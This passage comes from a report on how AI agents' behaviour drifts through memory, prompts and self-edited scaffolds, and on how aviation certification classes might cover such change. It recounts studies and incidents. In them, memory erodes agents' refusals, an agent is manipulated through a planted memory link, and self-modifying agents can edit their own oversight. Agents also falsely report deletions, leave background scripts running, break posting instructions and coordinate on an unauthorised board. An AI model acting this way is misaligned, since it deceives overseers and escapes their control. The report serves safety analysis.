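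*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a successor to ACE, treats ACE's three steps as one possible procedure and lets the system evolve the skills it uses to write its context, so U changes as well as m. The system's memories ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. In the paper's own comparison, the system reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

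### Compared with training the weights

Few experiments compare changing the context with changing the weights on the same tasks. The best-known comparison involves GEPA, a 2025 method that improves a prompt by repeatedly testing it, diagnosing errors and rewriting it. Zhang and colleagues report that GEPA achieved up to 10% to 20% higher accuracy than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* makes the weaker claim that GEPA can surpass reinforcement learning in some scenarios.

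On AppWorld, GEPA raised the plain agent's average by 4 points, while ACE raised it by 17 under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not train any weights on those tasks, so their results do not show whether ACE also beats weight training, or by how much. *SIA* found abilities that only weight updates produced. But GEPA's result, like the earlier comparison of in-context examples with training, suggests that changes outside the weights need not be small.

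### Copying past mistakes

An agent's own experience can also make it worse, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents built on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each stores past tasks with its own solutions, then retrieves the most similar ones to use as examples for a new task.

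The baseline in this study is a fixed memory of 100 to 180 prepared examples, so the results measure the effect of adding to a memory rather than having one. Xiong and colleagues compared this baseline with three rules for what to add: everything, only solutions that a language model judged good, and only solutions that matched the correct answer. They meant the last rule to simulate a human reviewer, although most human reviewers make some mistakes.

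| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything hurt two of the agents and made no real difference to the third. Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call experience following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, including any mistakes. If the agent then saves its new solution, it stores the mistake a second time.

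The researchers tested this explanation on the driving agent by replacing its stored solutions with correct ones and leaving the retrieval unchanged. The corrected version did better immediately. The gap kept widening when every solution was stored or when a language model was the judge. This is stronger evidence than a declining score would be, because the two versions differed only in the correctness of their memories.

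Wang and colleagues describe a less direct way for errors to persist. Many agents store lessons they infer from past attempts, with or without records of the attempts themselves. A faulty lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, and the agent stores a record of that action, from which it can later infer the same faulty lesson again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and point out that deleting the original lesson doesn't remove the records it influenced.

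That complicates the earlier claim that deleting Monday's rule would restore the tested behaviour. The claim is true if the rule is all the assistant stored. But suppose the assistant also keeps its finished plans as examples, and the airline deletes the rule on Saturday. Friday's plan, which defers the smoke detector for twelve days, is still in memory, and the assistant may derive the rule from it again. To restore the tested behaviour, the airline would have to know which records the assistant produced while following the rule.

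Wang and colleagues tested whether storing lessons does harm by comparing two versions of an agent that derived lessons from past attempts. One version discarded each lesson after the task, and the other saved it for later. The version that discarded its lessons did better in all four combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, it solved 54.7% of new tasks, while the version that saved them solved 26.7%. ReAct, which has no memory, solved 29.3%, so saving lessons cancelled the whole benefit of experience. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller (96.0% against 92.7%), and both versions did far better than ReAct, which solved 70.4%.

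These results support the advice to discard lessons more strongly than the theory of error reproduction. Wang and colleagues' only evidence for the loop itself is associations between earlier and later lessons, which they describe as consistent with the theory.

### Safety before and after

The studies discussed so far measure whether an agent does its job. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined whether agents that improve themselves stay safe. They looked at four things such an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). They use the symbol θ for all four, so an agent that saves a note has changed its θ. In this report's notation, only a change to the model is a change of weights.

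| What changes | How it changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model trains on tasks it makes up for itself | Differs by model | Lower safety scores for every model |
| Memory | The agent stores strategies from past programming tasks | Refuses 99.4% of requests for malicious code | Refuses 54.4% |
| Tools | The agent writes a tool for one task and reuses it in another | Not measured | Unsafe result in 65.5% of cases on average |
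| Workflow | A search program rearranges the steps to get more correct code | Refuses 36.3% of requests for malicious code | Refuses 5.6% |

The first row describes online learning on either reading, like the retraining in SEAL. Safety fell even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Freezing the weights would have prevented this decline, but not those in the second and fourth rows.

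In the memory experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through a standard set of ordinary software repairs three times and summarised the strategies that had worked. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with the strategies in its context. It refused 87 of them, compared with 159 before it had a memory, and the number it carried out successfully rose from 1 to 33.

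Nobody knows what in the strategies had this effect. The agent was compared with one that had no such text in its context, so the effect could have come from what the agent had learned or just from having a lot of material about programming in its context. An, Zhang and Dredze had already found that harmless documents can make a safe model less safe. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since the agent would have this material in its context whenever it used its memory.

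A second experiment tested agents that learn from ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a questionable shortcut had earned high ratings. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the histories, but with them the models took the shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises. The rate is high partly because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, so it does not indicate how often such histories would arise in real use.

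They therefore also let one arise by itself. A customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund some time after round 50, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An inspector who ran the same test every ten rounds would have passed the agent five times before the collapse. Self-training, by contrast, made models less safe only gradually, which gives an inspector more warning.

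Agents also produced unsafe outcomes when they reused their own tools. In one of 25 cases, the agent writes a tool to unpack a harmless archive, then has to unpack a second archive that may contain a file path crafted to reach the system's password file. Across eight models, the share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Often the tool itself was sound but the agent left out a check that the new situation required, so approving the tool when it was written would not have caught the failure. For Claude Sonnet 4, this happened in 40% of cases, while the tool was defective in 28%.

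The workflow experiment began with a single step, in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation for correct code, the search program had produced a workflow in which the model writes three answers independently and then selects the best. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was for malware, it chose the more complete malware. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although a reviewer would probably see nothing wrong with the workflow. The change was in s alone, not in m or θ.

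Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself helped somewhat. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Nobody attacked any of these agents, but an attacker can also steer an agent's later behavior by planting content in its memory.

### A memory of the user

Many chatbots keep a profile of each user, condensed from past conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether such profiles make models too agreeable. Over two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then had five models respond to requests for personal advice, with and without material from these conversations, and used a language model to judge whether each response found any fault with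 the user's behaviour.

Profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Full conversations increased Llama 4 Scout's agreement by 25%, but profiles had no significant effect on it. GPT 5.1's agreement didn't change significantly with either. GPT 5.1 was the newest of the five, so developers may be able to train the problem away, but one model is weak evidence for that.

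Jain and colleagues also included a control that most memory studies lack, in which they gave the models artificial conversations unrelated to the user. Agreement still rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For these two models, part of the effect therefore came from having any conversation in the context, not from learning about the user.

The students themselves rated a different set of answers, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained political topics. The explanations moved towards a student's views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. This looks more like learning, because the effect depended on what the model had inferred about the student. The equivalent in an airline would be an assistant that has learned which planners like to defer repairs and objects less when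 those planners ask for a deferral.

### Agents that edit their own code

A self-modifying scaffold adds a line to the notation:

sₜ₊₁ = V(sₜ, mₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

V is whatever procedure rewrites the prompts, tools or code. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003 as a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that no feasible version existed before language-model agents, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 then replaced the proof with testing. Unlike a proof, a test covers only the conditions under which it is run.

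The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it selects one or more parents from the archive and gives each the task of changing its own code. The system tests each changed copy as a new agent, adds those that qualify to the archive, and discards the rest. Older agents stay available as parents, so a later round can return to a line that had seemed unpromising.

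Selection by test score can preserve any defect that the test doesn't measure. Shao's workflow experiment is a small example, since the search program selected only for correct code, not for keeping the refusals. A score can also reward the wrong behavior, as when the service agent learned from the customer's high rating to give refunds.

The agents in the archive can't change how the system selects parents or maintains the archive, so one part of V stays out of their reach. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a system with fewer restrictions. Its first agent could open and overwrite files, run commands and delegate work to sub-agents, and it came with oversight mechanisms. The agent could edit all of these, including the oversight mechanisms. If an approval relied on a monitor inside such a scaffold, the agent could weaken the monitor while trying to work faster, without intending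 to escape control.

Later systems have made more of their parts editable or changed how they choose among agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents, from 2026, makes the modification procedure editable, so the procedure can rewrite itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The survey also covers Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem.

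The timing of the rewriting matters a great deal for approval. A developer could run the Darwin Gödel Machine for a month, pick one agent from the archive, freeze its code and test it like any other product. The search would then be part of development. Live-SWE-agent writes new tools as part of doing its job, so freezing its scaffold would make it a different and presumably worse agent.

A developer can still test each change before it takes effect. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, coding agents work over 123 rounds to write programs for a robot, extend its library of skills and install outside models for perception and planning. Every change has to pass physical tests in simulation before the robot uses it. As with the automatic tests in *Memento-Skills*, somebody has to decide in advance what the tests should cover, including situations that nobody had in mind when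 the first skill was added.

### Chance and time

Some differences between an agent with memory and one without may be due to chance. On the 30-question AIME test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 11 questions correctly with an empty sheet and 15 with its notes. If the questions are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 13 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. GPT-4o's jump from 19 to 99 puzzles solved out of 100 is far too big to be due to chance.

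Memory also makes chance harder to measure. In an agent that stores nothing, a lucky answer affects one task. In an agent with a memory, the agent may save it and do better on everything that follows. If Y is the agent's score and m the memory it has built up by the time of the test, the variance of Y has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | m)] + Var(E[Y | m])

An agent's test scores vary in two ways. The score varies when one agent with one particular memory repeats the test, and the average score varies between copies that started out identical and then built up different memories. Repeating the test with a single memory measures only the first kind of variation. To estimate the second, the experimenter has to rerun the whole series of tasks several times, wiping the memory before each run.

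Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with three random seeds. In three of the four combinations, scores varied more between seeds when the agent saved its lessons than when it discarded them. With Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, the standard deviation was 6.1 points with saved lessons and 2.9 without. Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but greater variation is what one would expect if saved lessons make the effects of small accidents permanent. Shao's account of the refund that changed an agent follows only one simulated history, and another copy of that agent might have gone 100 rounds without granting an unreasonable refund, or granted one in the first week.

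The experiments are also short. The largest memory in Xiong's study ended with 2,411 records, which an assistant saving fifty notes a day would exceed in seven weeks. The feedback usually came from an answer key, a program that ran or failed to run, or a simulated customer. Jain and colleagues worked with real people, but their 38 students talked to the chatbot before the researchers tested how the stored conversations affected other models' advice. The students couldn't respond to that advice, so their reactions never became part of the next memory.

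## What has been seen in deployed systems with long contexts and memory

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now store memories about their users, and a user's reaction to one answer can become part of the memory used to generate the next.

### Memory in everyday assistants

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, and the next conversation can use them. A mistake can therefore reach other conversations immediately. In an older version, which a few organisations still have, it can take up to a day because past chats are summarised every 24 hours. Since August 2026, Claude's chats have also shared one memory with Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks (Anthropic, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*), so a passing remark in a chat can affect Cowork's later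 work. The coding agent Claude Code does not share this memory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT draws on a wider range of material, and what it gathers from past chats can change as the system updates its selection of what is useful to remember. A remembered item can therefore change without anyone editing it.

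In August 2025, Google began using past chats to personalise Gemini's answers, with the setting on by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. By March 2026, adult subscribers in the United States could also connect services such as Gmail and YouTube, but these connections are off until the user opts in.

| | What it draws on | What the user can do | Setting for personal accounts |
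|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats, standing instructions and, on some plans, files and connected apps | Correct the summary, delete saved memories and chats, disconnect apps | On by default, according to press reports |
| Claude | Entries sorted by topic and, on paid plans, a search of past chats | Read, edit or delete each topic | On by default |
| Gemini | Past chats, saved instructions and, for some subscribers, connected apps | Edit saved instructions, delete chats, disconnect apps | On by default for past chats, off for apps |

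OpenAI does not state in its help article whether memory is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts. Popular Science reports that it is, and BGR reported an exception for the European Union in an older guide. The default matters because a developer's test with an empty memory accurately describes a new account, but becomes less accurate as the account accumulates memories.

Deleting a memory can take several steps. Deleting a chat does not remove the memories that Claude or ChatGPT saved from it. To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Google warns that Gemini may find the information again in a connected app if the user deletes only the chats. Similarly, the maintenance assistant could derive Monday's rule again from Friday's stored plan.

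OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and that the sources listed under a response may not include everything that shaped it. A certifier therefore could not use these screens to get a complete record of m, or of the part of m that reached the context c.

These memories belong to individual accounts. If each of the airline's planners had their own account, Monday's rule would affect only the planner who made the correction, and Friday's planner would still get the original behaviour. But the airline would have as many versions of the assistant as it had planners, all from one approved design. With Claude, the airline could switch memory off for the whole organisation. It could not view or edit an individual planner's memory entries in the product, although data exports include them.

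The makers restrict memory mostly to protect privacy. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never saves financial account numbers. OpenAI leaves its newer form of memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and warns that its agreement on patient data does not cover the feature. Monday's rule would pass all these filters because it contains no personal information. Anthropic says it also evaluates memory to help keep users safe, but it gives no results on its help page.

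### Agents that can edit their own instructions

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, tools, a scheduler and persistent memory. It stores most of what distinguishes one agent from another in a folder of text files. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, one file defines the agent's persona, another describes the person it assists, and MEMORY.md holds long-term memories distilled from daily notes. AGENTS.md contains behavioural rules and safety guidelines, and OpenClaw loads it at the start of every session.

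The agent can edit all of these files, so it can change its scaffold s (AGENTS.md) as easily as its memory m (MEMORY.md). On the parameter reading, which counts only changes to the model's parameters as learning, even an agent that deleted its own safety guidelines would not count as having learned.

OpenClaw's memory is easier to inspect than ChatGPT's because an owner can open the files in any text editor. But the files don't contain the whole configuration. Bau Lab, a research group that runs several OpenClaw agents, describes them in *OpenClaw AI Agents* as "installing tools they need, fixing bugs they encounter, and documenting what they learn".

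### Six agents in a live laboratory

Members of that group took part in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed field study of such agents so far. The study ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and permission to run commands and edit its own files.

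In the case closest to the maintenance assistant's, a researcher who was not the agent's owner persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in its memory file. The document was stored outside Ash's machine, where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added invented holidays with rules for each. When the researcher told Ash to check what day it was, Ash followed the new rules and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

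The link in Ash's memory was the same before and after the harmful edits. A technician could have compared the weights and the memory file with earlier copies and found no relevant difference. The document was part of m, but only an outsider controlled it. Saving the link counts as learning on the behaviour reading. The later edits were more like an outsider replacing a component.

In another case, a fresh context made the agent less safe. Ash had refused a researcher's requests for information about other people. When the researcher switched to the owner's display name in the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's ID number had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of these attempts. There it accepted the false name and followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and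 persona. Limiting session length would contain goal drift, but it would also make agents forget good reasons for suspicion like these.

Deleting a memory can fail in the opposite way. Ash had named several researchers in a public post, and one of them demanded that it erase what it knew. Ash removed the names from its memory files and replied that the record was gone. It then acknowledged knowing the researcher in another conversation, because the names were still in the context of the current session. An operator who deletes a bad rule from memory would therefore also have to end every session that has already read it.

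Some changes were outside both memory and the context. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Resetting its memory would not have stopped them. In a later test, Ash and a second agent had instructions to reply to each other's posts. They did so for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and wrote a new skill for coordinating agents.

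The agents passed on useful experience too. An agent called Doug had worked out, with human help, how to download research papers. When a researcher asked Doug to teach another agent, Mira, Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked the download. Doug then suggested another address, which worked. Mira could now do a task it had not managed before, although its weights had not changed.

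Shapira and colleagues looked for individual, concrete failures without trying to estimate how often they happen. The agents withstood many of the attacks. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a request that came with fake signs of authority, and several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the cases.

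### OpenAI's long-running model

A developer can also run into such failures without looking for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods and made available to some of its staff. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

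OpenAI also found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs of work. OpenAI gives no figures, but the finding agrees with the experiments on long conversations and goal drift. It is also more credible because admitting it goes against the company's interest.

In one run, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model did that instead. OpenAI presents this as a case of excessive persistence. Its account doesn't establish whether the model had lost track of the first instruction or was still aware of it and followed the second anyway.

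OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and built on the method. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark. It found the submission, used the discoveries and credited them. One agent's output had become part of the context of another developer's agent, and OpenAI could not remove it from there.

After the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. A developer with a certified frozen model could have added the evaluations and the monitor, but could not have retrained the model.

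OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks since. It concludes from the episode that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release models in stages and watch them closely. This conclusion suits a company that wants to release models before it fully understands them. But the failures support OpenAI's narrower point that an evaluation should include runs as long as those in actual use.

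### A message board among isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation, intending each to work in isolation. The evaluation led to the Hugging Face incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised.

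METR found that the agents using the board reached milestones that even long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents assigned work to one another and developed conventions for managing shared resources, with signals such as HOLD and VETO, though coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Agents also joined activity they recognised as outside their assignments, which METR attributes partly to their belief that doing so would be useful to the group and partly to a general inclination to help their "peers".

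The board served as a shared memory that no developer had included in the configuration. Agents that started on the third or fourth day could read what earlier agents had worked out. METR notes that resetting an agent's software environment would have returned its own memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Clearing an agent's context therefore does not restore its tested behaviour for long if the agent can read the same messages again.

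This happened over a few days during an evaluation, so it is weak evidence about agents in ordinary service. METR's investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The inclination to help peers may already have been in the weights, and the board may only have given the agents an opportunity to act on it. Either way, a test of one isolated agent would probably not have revealed it.

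### Finding the cause

These cases show that agents' behaviour changes in use. To find which part of the configuration caused a change, an investigator has to rerun the agent with only that part altered, as Xiong and colleagues did with the driving agent's memory.

METR could not do this for the main model in the incident because it had no access to the model. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers had no access either. OpenAI did replay some of the situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved, to test the new monitor. The company cautions that the model doesn't always repeat the same action, because its outputs vary by chance and the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

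The configuration of the live laboratory also changed for reasons unrelated to the agents' experience. Shapira and colleagues upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, midway through the study, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to start. If an agent became more active after that date, it might have learned something, or its scheduler might have started working.

Another agent, Quinn, repeatedly broke off its answers with an "unknown error" when researchers raised topics politically sensitive in China, such as the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The researchers attribute this to the company that hosts Quinn's model. If they are right, a host can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights, scaffold, retrieval store or memory, so a complete description of the configuration would have to include the hosting service.

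To trace Friday's deferral of the smoke detector, the airline would need to know what was in the assistant's memory at the time. Anthropic's audit log for enterprise customers records when an owner switches memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits an entry. If a planner noticed the mistake on Friday evening and deleted the rule, a log like that would not record the deletion, and an investigator on Monday might find the assistant exactly as the developer had tested it.

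## Certified aircraft systems that already change in service

Aircraft already carry approved equipment whose stored contents change after certification. A navigation computer constantly revises its estimate of the aircraft's position, airlines load new navigation data every four weeks, and manufacturers design some software for airlines to alter. Regulators accept these changes as state, data and user-modifiable software, respectively. NASA has also flown a control system that learned in flight, but no regulator has approved one for commercial aircraft. An applicant could try to put an agent's memory in any of these four classes, and would then have to meet that class's conditions.

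### State: the Kalman filter

A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose a navigation computer tracks one number, the distance flown along a route. It stores an estimate x̂ and a variance P, which is the squared error it expects in that estimate. Between measurements it adds u, the distance that the aircraft's speed implies, and increases the variance by a fixed amount Q because speed readings are imperfect:

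x̂⁻ = x̂ + u

P⁻ = P + Q

When a measurement z arrives, with a known variance R, the filter corrects itself:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − x̂⁻)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

If the filter predicts 100 km with a variance of 4, and a radio beacon gives 103 km with a variance of 1, then K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 102.4 km with a variance of 0.8. In the notation used for agents, x̂ and P are the memory m, and these equations are the update rule U, which changes m without changing the program.

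Engineers can certify this because they can declare the state space in advance. Here it is two numbers, and in a real system it is a longer list, each with a unit and a physical range. They can also check the update rule line by line, since it is ordinary arithmetic. Most usefully, they can calculate the expected error before the aircraft flies, because K and P don't depend on the measured values. If Q and R are both 1, P and K both settle at about 0.62, whatever the starting value of P. Each new measurement then cuts the influence of older ones to 38% of what it was, so after ten more measurements, a bad one has less than a ten-thousandth of its original effect.

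This assumes that the designers estimated the noise correctly, so they usually add a check on the measurements. In the example, the difference between measurement and prediction should have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 km. A filter that rejected measurements more than three standard deviations from the prediction would accept 103 km and reject 110 km.

A text memory meets these conditions poorly. A developer can declare a maximum length and a format, but that still permits far more memories than anyone could examine. The update rule is fixed, but it often includes a call to the language model, so the developer can't say beforehand what it will do. In one routine update, for example, the cheat sheet lost nearly all its contents. The memory also has nothing that corresponds to P. Monday's rule about deferring repairs includes no estimate of how wrong it might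 be for a smoke detector, and it doesn't fade as new notes arrive.

Some notes could pass, for example one recording whether a hangar has a jack for wide-body aircraft. That is a yes-or-no fact, so the developer could give each hangar one field, have ordinary program code update it, and test the assistant with both values. If the assistant's memory held only such fields, an engineer could reasonably call it state. But the assistant could then record only the kinds of fact its developer foresaw, which excludes most of what planners would want to teach it.

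### Data: navigation databases

National authorities publish changes to routes, waypoints and approach procedures every 28 days, on the same dates. Data suppliers compile the changes, convert them to the format each navigation computer reads, and send them to airlines, which load them without recertifying the computer.

DO-200B, called ED-76A in Europe, is the standard for processing aeronautical data. It requires organisations to agree on the data quality that the end use needs. This covers accuracy, resolution, completeness, format, timeliness, traceability to the source, and the degree of assurance that the data has not been corrupted. Each organisation in the chain checks the data it receives, controls the tools it uses and reports errors back to the supplier. Regulators can then approve the process instead of inspecting every database.

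This works because the program that reads the data is fixed, and its manufacturer has tested how it handles every kind of entry. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a research report published by the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) describe a simple case in which an onboard program looks up its parameters in a table according to airspeed and temperature. They don't count the program as adaptive because, although its behaviour changes during the flight, engineers worked out all its possible responses beforehand.

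A navigation database contains coordinates and procedures that the computer carries out, such as flying a heading until the aircraft reaches a given altitude. Suppliers have to build every procedure from a standard list of leg types. A wrong entry is dangerous because it can send an aircraft to the wrong place, but it cannot create a new leg type or make the computer ignore one of its own limits.

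A language model has no such list. A page from the maintenance manual enters the same context as the airline's standing instructions, and the model may treat any sentence in it as an instruction. The agent Ash, for example, followed invented holiday rules in a document that it had only linked to. Text can also affect a model without containing an instruction. An and colleagues found that safe documents made a safe model less safe. A process like DO-200B would therefore establish that the airline's manuals are accurate and up to date, but not that the assistant reads them correctly.

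The assistant's own notes would not easily meet even the quality requirements. The airline could make Monday's rule traceable by logging which conversation produced it. But the rule has no expiry date, it is incomplete because it omits the reading light, and no one checked it before it took effect. The airline could hold all new notes for 28 days and review them together, but at fifty notes a day it would have 1,400 to review each cycle. The note about the missing jack, which the assistant wrote on Tuesday and needed on Thursday, would also arrive weeks too late.

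### Parameter files and software that airlines may change

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, provides for files of settings that software reads when it runs, called parameter data items. They may hold, for example, calibration values or switches that activate optional functions. Afuzion's *PDI’s*, a guide from an aviation training company, explains that these files influence the software's behaviour, and can even alter the order in which parts of the program run, without changing the executable code.

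This is similar to a frozen model with a changing memory, and DO-178C still applies to the file when the code stays the same. According to RTCA (2024), which publishes the standard, its objectives include that the file is "correct and complete" and that the developer has verified it. The first of these applies even at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives.

A developer may verify the file separately from the code only if the code handles every file that fits the declared structure and the developer can verify all the behaviour that the file's contents can cause. Otherwise, the developer has to test the file and the code together. A language model can't meet the second condition, because nobody can list everything that a paragraph of instructions might cause it to do. A prompt file could still qualify as a parameter data item, but each new version would need testing with the model.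 If the assistant's memory were such an item, each new note would also need testing with the model.

An agent memory that is empty at release raises a problem that aviation engineers have already faced. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) discusses how a developer can show that a parameter file is correct and complete if the file is still empty when the authority certifies the system. For a conventional file, the declared structure at least limits what someone may add later.

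DO-178C also recognises user-modifiable software, which an airline may change within limits set at certification without asking the authority to review each change. The most important condition is that the modifiable part must not be able to interfere with the safe operation of the non-modifiable part. *DO-248C*, a companion document that answers common questions about the standard, adds that the software must be modifiable only by the means provided. The FAA's order on software approval (2017) also covers the tools that protect the non-modifiable components.

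Storing the maintenance assistant's weights in a read-only file keeps anyone from altering them, but DO-178C calls for protecting the model's safe operation, which is harder. Shao's programming agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had stored strategies from past tasks, even though its weights had not changed. Conventional software can run in separate partitions, so that a fault in one cannot overwrite another's memory or use up its processing time. A language model has no equivalent partitions, because its attention layers combine information from all the tokens in the context, including the developer's rules and the airline's notes.

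The results differ for prompts, skill files and self-written tools:

- An airline that edits the assistant's standing instructions through one administration screen meets the requirement for a single means of change. It still can't show that the new wording leaves the developer's safety rules fully effective.
- A skill file that contains program code can run in a restricted environment where it can't overwrite anything important. This is real protection in the sense of DO-178C, but it ends when the skill's output enters the model's context.
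- A tool that the agent writes for itself doesn't fit the class well, since the class assumes that people at the airline decide on a change and answer for it. An agent that can run commands and edit its own files also has many means of change. If it can edit its own oversight mechanisms, as the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* could, it fails the protection condition completely.

An applicant could instead draw the boundary between the agent and a separate, conventional program that reads the deferral limits from an approved table and rejects any plan that exceeds them. The checking program would then be the protected part, and the whole agent, including its model and memory, would be the modifiable part. On Friday the assistant would still propose to defer the smoke detector for twelve days, but the checker would reject the plan because the limit is three. The checker would catch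 only violations of written rules, so a poor plan that broke none of them would still pass.

### Learning: neural networks on an F-15

NASA tested a similar arrangement on a heavily modified F-15. Its Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. A conventional control system used a simplified model of the aircraft to convert the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces. Small neural networks added corrections based on the difference between the intended and the actual response.

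Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. The pitch network had just seven weights. It multiplied each by an input, such as the angle of attack, and added the results. The weights changed according to

dW/dt = −G(e·B + L·|e|·W)

where W is the vector of weights, e the error signal, B the inputs and G the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't grow without limit. The computer applied this rule 80 times a second in flight, which is online learning on both the parameter reading and the behaviour reading.

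To simulate damage, the engineers reversed the response of the canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones. This made the aircraft less stable. They varied the reversed response from 0.5 to 1.75 times the normal strength and measured the phase margin, which indicates how much extra delay the control loop could tolerate before becoming unstable.

| Canard setting (normal is 1) | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
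|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | Not flown |

Learning restored nearly all the lost margin when the simulated damage was severe, but made almost no difference when it was mild. The aircraft also followed the pilot's commands more closely, though not closely enough to meet the project's target.

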